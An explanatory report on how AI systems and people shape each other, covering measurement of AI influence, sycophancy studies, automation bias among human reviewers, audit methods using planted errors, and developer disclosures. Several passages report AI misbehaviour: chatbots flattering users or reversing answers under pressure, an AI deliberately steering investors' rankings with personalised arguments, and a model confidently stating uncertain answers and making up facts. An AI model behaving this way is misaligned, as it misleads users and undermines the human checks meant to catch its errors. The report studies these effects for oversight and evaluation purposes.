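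Passing the calibration tests is weak evidence that the forecasts are any good. Suppose a school announces each pupil's chance of graduating, and everyone responds so strongly that pupils graduate with exactly the announced probability. If the school announces 50% for everyone, half of them graduate. An auditor who splits the pupils by sex, income or earlier marks will find that about half of each group graduated, so the forecast passes every calibration test. But it doesn't distinguish the pupils who graduated from those who didn't. The school could have announced 90% for everyone and passed the same tests, with far more graduates.

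In Perdomo's own example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a tiny fraction more is right on average and passes every continuous test almost perfectly. This forecaster's average squared error is still about 0.25, close to the worst possible. Forecasting 0% every time would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

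Someone who saw only the school's forecasts and the outcomes would have no reason to suspect that the forecasts had influenced anyone. An auditor could notice that a forecast of 50% for every pupil fails to distinguish between them, but a model that distinguishes well may be influencing people too. Rising accuracy is no better a guide, since Naito and Shirado's fake predictor became more accurate over five rounds without changing.

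To detect whether predictions influence outcomes, researchers have to vary the predictions and see whether the outcomes change. Comparing people who happened to get different predictions is not enough, because if a doctor predicts death for the sickest patients, more of them will die whether or not the prediction has any effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore assign predictions at random, which can be done while collecting data for a model that is not yet in use. Their test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way, so it could miss the effect of a prediction that helps some people and harms others.

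### How large a comparison has to be

Small effects require very large groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who do something in each of two groups, the number of people needed per group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who stay at home with a four-day headache from 50% to 51%. Detecting this change would take about 39,000 people per group, while most laboratory experiments on AI advice have between 50 and a few hundred per group. The effect may still matter, because one percentage point of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people.

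Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a sample size of about 19,200 for the same shift, but it leaves out the 80% requirement, so a study of that size would detect the shift only about half the time. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few to detect very small differences.

The study needs more people if some of the comparison group use the chatbot too. If half of them do, and it affects them as much as it affects the other group, 50.5% of the comparison group will stay at home. That halves the difference between the groups, and because the formula squares the difference, the study needs four times as many people.

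| Share of the comparison group that also uses the chatbot | Remaining difference, in percentage points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39,000 |
| Half | 0.5 | 157,000 |
| Three-quarters | 0.25 | 628,000 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.1 | 3.9 million |

A large AI company could run an experiment with hundreds of thousands of users, but few outside researchers could.

### The shrinking supply of people without AI

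METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began an experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software development. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these developers gained the most from AI, the remaining data would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

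A study of how chatbots affect beliefs could be biased if it asks people to give up a chatbot for a month, since those most willing to do so may be the ones chatbots influence least. People who have never used a chatbot are not a good comparison group, because they probably differ from users in other ways, such as age or attitude to technology. Chatbots also influence them indirectly, through the articles they read and the friends they talk to.

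Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that this is a deeper problem than contaminated training data, because cleaning the data cannot make people independent of AI again. They add that human behaviour was never a fixed standard, since writing, print, calculators and search engines all changed how people think.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's argument is about the direction of change, and they do not measure how much independence people have lost. It applies most strongly to broad habits such as vocabulary or style, but someone who uses AI every day may still never have seen its answer to a particular narrow question. Researchers can take advantage of this by inventing the task, as Vicente and Matute did with their imaginary disease.

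### What people can report about themselves

Asking people whether AI has changed them would avoid the need for a comparison group, but they often don't know. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in which researchers could check developers' impressions against recorded times. The 16 experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how current ones affect speed. But it shows that people can get even the direction of an effect wrong in work they know well.

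Influence on opinions is harder to check because it can't be timed. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI and then rank the companies again. The researchers chose in advance which ranking the AI would argue for. For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to details such as their job, income and values. The evidence about the companies was the same for everyone.

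People who got the personalised arguments changed their ranking more often than the others (59.2% compared with 35.0%) and moved further towards the AI's ranking. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, intelligence and the quality of its answers, so a researcher who tracked only these ratings would have missed the effect.

Participants who received personalised arguments did, however, rate the AI's influence on them higher, at an average of 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. Questions about influence may therefore reveal effects that questions about trust miss. These answers also have limits, because people in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment underestimated a biased algorithm's influence relative to an accurate one's.

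The size of the effect in Rahman and colleagues' study also depends on the measure. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's preferences by almost the same amount with and without personalisation. The personalised arguments seem to have changed how people ranked three similar companies more than how likely they were to invest in any of them.

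Some users notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Users described giving the chatbot deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, asking another chatbot the same question, and pretending to be someone else. Others became suspicious when the chatbot reversed its answer after they rephrased a question.

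Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of users notice it. Users' memories may also be unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as too agreeable, but OpenAI released its best-known flattering update in late April and soon withdrew it. The user may have meant an earlier April version. People can also recognise flattery without realising that it has changed their opinion.

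User ratings can also miss potential harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier identified conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and users had given these a thumbs-up more often than average.

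Sharma and colleagues found that users' approval was above average even when the conversation contained signs that the user had come to believe something false. But approval was below average when people had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, and many of those conversations contained expressions of regret. Ratings may therefore reflect only the harms that people have recognised by the time they give them. The study could not show how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the comparison does not prove that the risky content caused the higher approval.

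### When the measure changes too

The people who rate AI systems and answer surveys often use AI themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 77% of participants used AI tools at least daily. If AI changes what raters expect, the same score can come to mean something different.

Sycophancy can be measured by comparing how often AI models and people approve of users' actions, but the comparison could mislead if people adapt to the models. Suppose models approve of 60 actions in every 100 and people approve of 40, so models approve 50% more often. If people then learn from chatbots to be more approving and start approving of 50, the gap falls to 20%. The models would seem less sycophantic even though they had not changed.

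Researchers can test for this by keeping a fixed set of old answers and asking new raters to score them every year. If the scores change, the raters' standards have shifted. The test would keep researchers from mistaking a change in raters for a change in models, but it would not show whether AI caused the shift or which standard was better. AI graders need the same check whenever a new version replaces the old one.

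The sample can also change while the measure stays the same. Sharma and colleagues applied one classifier to rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that those with a risk of distortion had become more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This may be partly because models were making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, or 5%. If better models eliminate 400 complaints about simple errors, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600.

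Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The rise came soon after the release of two new Claude models but took several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it. They ruled out a shift towards riskier topics as the explanation because the rates rose within those topics too.

### Experiments without an AI-free group

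When nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare people who use different AI systems. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight.

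The same design could measure influence, for example by giving some people a more agreeable version of a chatbot and others a less agreeable one for several months, then testing everyone's judgement without it. Nobody would have to give up AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. But the comparison could not detect an effect that both versions have equally, such as making people's writing more uniform.

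Some studies can withhold a system's output from a random group. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out groups in medicine, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts. These patients' outcomes show what happens when predictions do not affect treatment, and developers can use the data to retrain the model. Withholding a prediction is hard to justify if it might save someone's life. Withholding a chatbot would rarely be dangerous, but participants could open a competitor's. A company could more easily withhold a single feature, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

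Other methods that Fybish and Susnjak review rely only on data from systems already in use. One estimates how a model's predictions affect outcomes by adding those predictions to the information used to forecast the outcomes. This works only if the data contain enough information to separate the predictions' effect from everything else that affects the outcome.

Developers can also estimate how people respond to a system by deploying slightly altered versions alongside the current one. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* uses this approach in a method for calculating how uncertain a repeatedly retrained model is when its use changes the data. The method needs a separate version for each adjustable number in the model, which is practical for a tax rate or a credit threshold but impossible for a language model with billions of such numbers. A chatbot's developer could still vary a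 few settings, such as its tone or how readily it disagrees.

Staggered releases are an easy way to create a temporary comparison group. If a company gives a new model to a random half of its users in March and to the rest in June, it can compare the halves for three months. This would have helped Sharma and colleagues separate the effect of the new Claude models from changes among users. But the comparison ends when everyone has the new model, so it would be too short to measure habits that take years to form. People in the early group may also influence those in the late group through what they write and say.

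### First judgements and old records

Researchers can detect gradual change in individuals by recording their judgements before the AI answers, as Glickman and Sharot did. Outside the laboratory, an app could ask users for their own estimate first in a random 5% of cases. This adds work, and people who have committed to an estimate may be more resistant to the AI's answer. Researchers also cannot tell from first judgements alone why those judgements changed. If users' estimates of journey times rise over a year, the cause could be the app's influence or worse traffic, so the study still needs a comparison group or a record of the actual times.

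Text and speech from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provide a baseline that later AI use can't affect. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates of AI use in biomedical papers and Yakura and colleagues' estimates of changes in podcasts both rely on such a baseline. But the baseline gets less useful with time. Extending a trend from 2018–2022 to 2025 is reasonable, while extending it to 2030 means projecting eight years ahead from five years of data. Yakura and colleagues' test with false release dates helps show whether a method detects AI influence where there is only ordinary change, but it can't show what language would have been like in 2030 without chatbots.

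Old records also contain only what someone thought to collect. Researchers can count the words in a podcast from 2021, but they can't go back and ask its listeners how they would have judged a quarrel with a friend.

### Access to conversations

The most detailed evidence of how people adapt to chatbots is in the AI companies' logs. For the main part of their study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked with statistics and summaries. They found that about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

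An outside survey could not have found such rare cases as efficiently, but the method has serious limits. Privacy rules restricted the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow users from week to week or see what they did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this figure as probably a minimum because people rarely return to report what happened. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the analysis of trends had to use rated ones.

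Errors by the classifier could push the figures in the other direction. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of all conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They published the classifier's instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't check the original conversations.

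Users can also donate their data, as Rutgers University's panel did. Donated logs can cover a whole year and include survey answers from the same person, so researchers can follow people in a way that Sharma and colleagues could not. However, people who agree to share their conversations may have less to hide, or may use chatbots differently from people who don't. Browser extensions can also change what users see, as in the experiment that rearranged search results, but an extension on a laptop misses what the same person does in a phone app.

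Companies can also give outside assessors access to evidence while limiting what the assessors publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings. The assessment did not concern users' conversations, where privacy would give a company another reason to withhold evidence.

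The European Union's Digital Services Act may give researchers a legal route to some of this data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must now open data to vetted researchers, assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing, and pay for a yearly outside audit. It has four months to comply, with a deadline of January 2027 according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

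Researchers do not yet know how much they will be able to see. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising it. Conversations about health may be covered, since OpenAI's Adam Fry has said ChatGPT searches the web for those. A long conversation about a family quarrel might not be, because it might involve no search.

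Even complete logs would lack a comparison group. They would be much more useful if they recorded which version of ChatGPT each person used and when it changed, because researchers could then compare people who received an update earlier with those who received it later.

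## Human reviewers who adapt to the system they check

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often ask a person to check its answers, and they can log every answer the person accepts or overrules. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools say in surveys that they reject nobody without human review. But reviewers adapt to AI systems as other users do, and developers may use the reviewers' approvals to train or judge the next version.

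### What a reviewer needs

Using a system can gradually erode the five things a reviewer needs to correct it: time to look at each case, information about the case and the system's record, authority to overrule the system, the skill to recognise a wrong answer, and a judgement formed independently of the system.

After an AI system gives 50 correct answers in a row, a reviewer may look less closely and a manager may assign more cases. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 on each of the rest, though they may have got faster with practice.

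Correcting an answer also takes effort. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other participants but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at judging. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

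Reviewers often lack information about how a system performs overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), when researchers tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice how often the program was wrong.

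People can also draw the wrong lesson from results they do see. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The effects of each decision took time to appear, and after a bad game participants often blamed the wrong adviser. The study was small and had no group with immediate feedback, so it can't show how much the delay contributed.

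A reviewer may keep the formal authority to overrule a system but find that authority harder to use. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. Disagreeing with a system is probably harder to justify when the system has a better record.

Reviewers can lose skill when an AI does part of their work, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. They can also fall behind because the system improves. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have been unable to tell when to accept its answers.

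### Automation bias in review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

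Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the effect in practice could be much smaller. Automation bias may also be partly a general tendency to follow wrong advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. This study was also small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

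Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

To study automation bias in hiring, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, including housekeeper and nurse practitioner, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates with no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a moderately biased AI, they favoured whichever group it favoured.

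Participants resisted the AI's recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time, HRD reports. Distrust gave limited protection, as even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some of the severe conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

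The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone clearly unsuitable. Equal qualifications also make such a bias hard to catch in real hiring, because each choice is defensible. The pattern appears only when someone counts the recommendations for each group, which a person reviewing one application at a time cannot do.

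### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
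- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

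These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

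The two articles address information, authority and skill directly, but they do not mention time, except perhaps as part of "support". For most systems, they protect independent judgement mainly by calling for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since in the experiments with the invented disease, noticing the AI's errors was not enough to stop people from repeating them.

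Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. An organisation might therefore rely on how often reviewers overrule the system, a number it already has.

### Why fewer overrides can be a bad sign

Suppose an insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of the errors. A year later, the AI gets 80 of 1,000 claims wrong and the reviewers catch 24. For simplicity, assume they never overrule a correct decision.

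| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides (errors caught) | 60 | 24 |
| Errors passed | 40 | 56 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% |

Overrides have fallen by 60%, but 16 more customers receive a wrong decision because the reviewers' decline outweighed the AI's improvement. If the reviewers had still caught 60% of the errors, they would have made 48 overrides and passed 32 errors. Therefore, 12 of the 36 fewer overrides are due to the better AI and 24 to weaker review.

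The insurer can't learn this from the override count. If the AI had made only 40 errors and the reviewers had still caught 60% of them, the log would also contain 24 overrides, but the reviewers would have missed only 16 errors.

The mistake can also enter the feedback loop. If the developer treats every approved decision as correct, the AI's error rate appears to fall from 6% to 2.4%, when it has fallen from 10% to 8%. A new model trained on these records would learn from 56 wrong decisions marked as right.

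### Planting cases with known answers

The insurer can separate the two causes by planting old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, each with a wrong AI decision attached. Suppose it plants 50 such claims among the real ones each year. If reviewers catch 30 in the first year and 15 in the second, their catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30%. The insurer can then estimate the AI's real errors:

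AI errors ≈ overrides of real cases / share of planted errors caught = 24 / 0.3 = 80

If the reviewers had caught 30 of the planted errors again, the estimate would have been 24 / 0.6 = 40, and the fall in overrides would have suggested that the system was making fewer errors.

Fifty planted claims are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 30%, but they give only a rough estimate of how many errors were passed. Catching 15 of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 19% to 44%, so the number of errors passed could be between about 30 and 100.

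The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that took knowledge of emissions rules to spot. If the insurer planted only obvious slips and reviewers caught 82% of them, the insurer would estimate that the AI had made 29 errors and reviewers had missed only five, when the AI had actually made 80 and reviewers had missed 56.

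The insurer should also plant some correct decisions, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Beck and colleagues therefore measure both how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. People with a less favourable attitude to AI accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. They were more accurate overall in this test, where more than half of the AI's answers were wrong. With an AI that is right 92% of the time, the same suspicion could do more harm than good.

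### Where people and AI did better together

The strongest evidence that human review can work well with AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two of them read it.

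*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez.

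The trial mainly tested whether more women would be diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which could happen if radiologists relied on the AI and missed tumours. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim, but did not show that AI reduces these cancers.

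The trial compared two ways of working, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from the marks on the images and how much came from giving risky cases a second reader. It tested one AI system in one country and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. The results are averages, so they don't show whether radiologists became less likely to catch the AI's errors over time.

These results are compatible with the finding that readers do worse on cancers an AI misses. If the AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, and readers find 39% of those ten instead of 71%, they miss about three more cancers. But they still find more cancers overall if the AI helps them find four more of the other 90.

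In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI assistance also raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in such tasks because a doctor can check a marked area quickly by looking at it. Checking a written diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This would explain why GPT-4 helped doctors so little in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

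### Remedies and their evidence

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach did better than conventional reading, but it also added the AI as a third reader, so the study can't show how much the radiologists' independence contributed.

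Deciding first protects the current case better than later ones, because people's first answers can drift towards the AI's bias, as they did with the sad and happy faces. It also takes longer, which could use up much of the time AI saves. An organisation could ask for a first decision in a random sample of cases and compare those decisions over time to detect drift.

Planted cases are a good way to measure how well people review, but there is less evidence that they improve it. The experiments above used planted errors to test people and did not examine whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often doctors disagree with an AI and auditing their unaided performance, but says researchers still need to validate both measures. Organisations also have to make sure that a planted error never leads to a real decision.

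Periods of work without AI can reveal lost skill, but it is less clear whether they restore it. The people who diagnosed the invented disease kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it, but those sessions lasted only minutes, so longer or more regular practice might work better. Doctors working without AI could also miss growths that it would have found. Hospitals can avoid this by testing doctors on old recordings.

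Double review helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each of the insurer's reviewers catches 30% of errors independently, two of them will catch 51%, or 41 of the 80. But suppose 40 of the errors are easier, and each reviewer catches 60% of those and none of the other 40. Each still catches 30% overall, but together they catch only 34 errors. Seeing the same AI answer first could make their mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can make their work look better than it is.

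A second reviewer is also expensive, and the Swedish trial suggests that organisations don't need one for every case. In that trial, only the mammograms that the AI scored as riskier got a second human reader. This saves a great deal of work, but the amount of human checking then depends on the system that people are supposed to check.

Organisations can also give reviewers a second AI that looks for errors in the first one's answers. Suppose it flags 60 of the insurer's 80 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others. They would catch 50 errors instead of 24. But they would miss 18 of the 20 unflagged errors, because they would take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer was correct, much as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done.

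The second AI will add less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. This is a real risk, because the errors of different companies' models matched closely in Spiro's forecasting comparison. The insurer would therefore need to plant some errors that the second AI does not flag and check how many its reviewers still catch.

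## What disclosing assumptions can and cannot reveal

The insurer's reviewers would have an easier job if the developer told them which kinds of claim the AI tends to get wrong. Developers know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as where the training data came from, who rated the answers and which tests they skipped. They also make assumptions about people, often without stating them. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings acts as if a thumbs-up means a good answer, whether or not anyone there believes it.

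### Six assumptions a developer may make

| Assumption | What the developer would disclose | Evidence against it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data are independent of earlier models | How much of the text dates from after chatbots became common, and how much comes from the company's own products | New human text has moved towards the model's habits, compared with text from before its release | Ideas that people got from a chatbot and put into their own words |
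| Preferences are stable | When people gave their ratings, and how long the company keeps using them | The same people rate the same old answers differently a year later | Whether their earlier or later judgement was better |
| Raters can judge quality | Who the raters are, what they can check and how often they agree with experts | Raters prefer answers that experts or later events show to be wrong | Mistakes that the experts share |
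| Users resemble raters | What share of users give ratings, and how they differ from the rest | A random sample of users, when asked, rates answers differently | The views of people who refuse to answer or have already left |
| Deployment leaves outcomes unchanged | What the company expects the system to change, and whether it kept a comparison group | Outcomes differ between people who got different versions at random | Effects that every version has |
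| Users' trust follows accuracy | Where the system is accurate, and how often users act on right and wrong answers | Users accept wrong answers nearly as often as right ones | What users do after they close the app |

None of these assumptions is exactly true, so outsiders would learn little if a developer said only that it makes them. They would learn more if the developer also said how far it thinks each assumption is from true, and what result would make it change its training.

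Failures of different assumptions can also look alike. Suppose 100 users rate a chatbot's answers, and 60 of them like flattery. If half of the other 40 stop rating, approval of flattering answers rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who saw only the approval rate could mistake this for a change in preferences.

The stability of preferences is especially hard to test because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, asking people about their preferences can change them. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were the same. A developer testing whether preferences have changed therefore has to repeat the question in the same words, and should publish that wording.

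### What developers publish now

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its training, tests and risks. The training-data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data only as "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The same section of the card for the earlier GPT-5.6 was more informative because it also listed information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

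The training-data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It does not mention users' conversations, though "private datasets" could include them. Anthropic does disclose that it pays crowd workers for "preference selection", which presumably means choosing between answers. To judge whether these workers can recognise a good answer, an outsider would also need their instructions and a measure of how often they agree with experts. The passage on crowd workers includes neither.

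In the same card, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model also made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Both findings are useful warnings that users' trust may not follow accuracy, but they describe the model's behaviour and not whether users believed the wrong answers.

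Users can also affect the tests. OpenAI evaluates its models on conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. It chose these examples because earlier models had not handled them well. This makes the tests more realistic, but if chatbots change what people ask and how they ask it, they also change the standard by which OpenAI judges new models.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reveals more about the feedback loop than the data section of the model's system card. In the summary, OpenAI reports that it trained the model on users' interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It reports that it did not train the model on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, which is unsurprising because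 it dated the summary a day before the model's release in the EU.

ChatGPT conversations contain earlier models' answers and people's reactions to them, so the human data for GPT-6 Astra were not independent of those models. OpenAI also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and crawled the web until about May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But the summary does not mention ratings or give the share of the data that came from users, so an outsider can't tell whether that share was 0.01% or 10%.

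OpenAI also names users as a source in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Anyone who read only the data section of the latest system card would miss this.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age. Outsiders can test whether a model follows such a rule in a given conversation. But users can still become dependent on a model that follows it, because dependence can develop over months of conversations that each look harmless.

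### How much companies disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

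The fall since 2024 is not based on a like-for-like comparison, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

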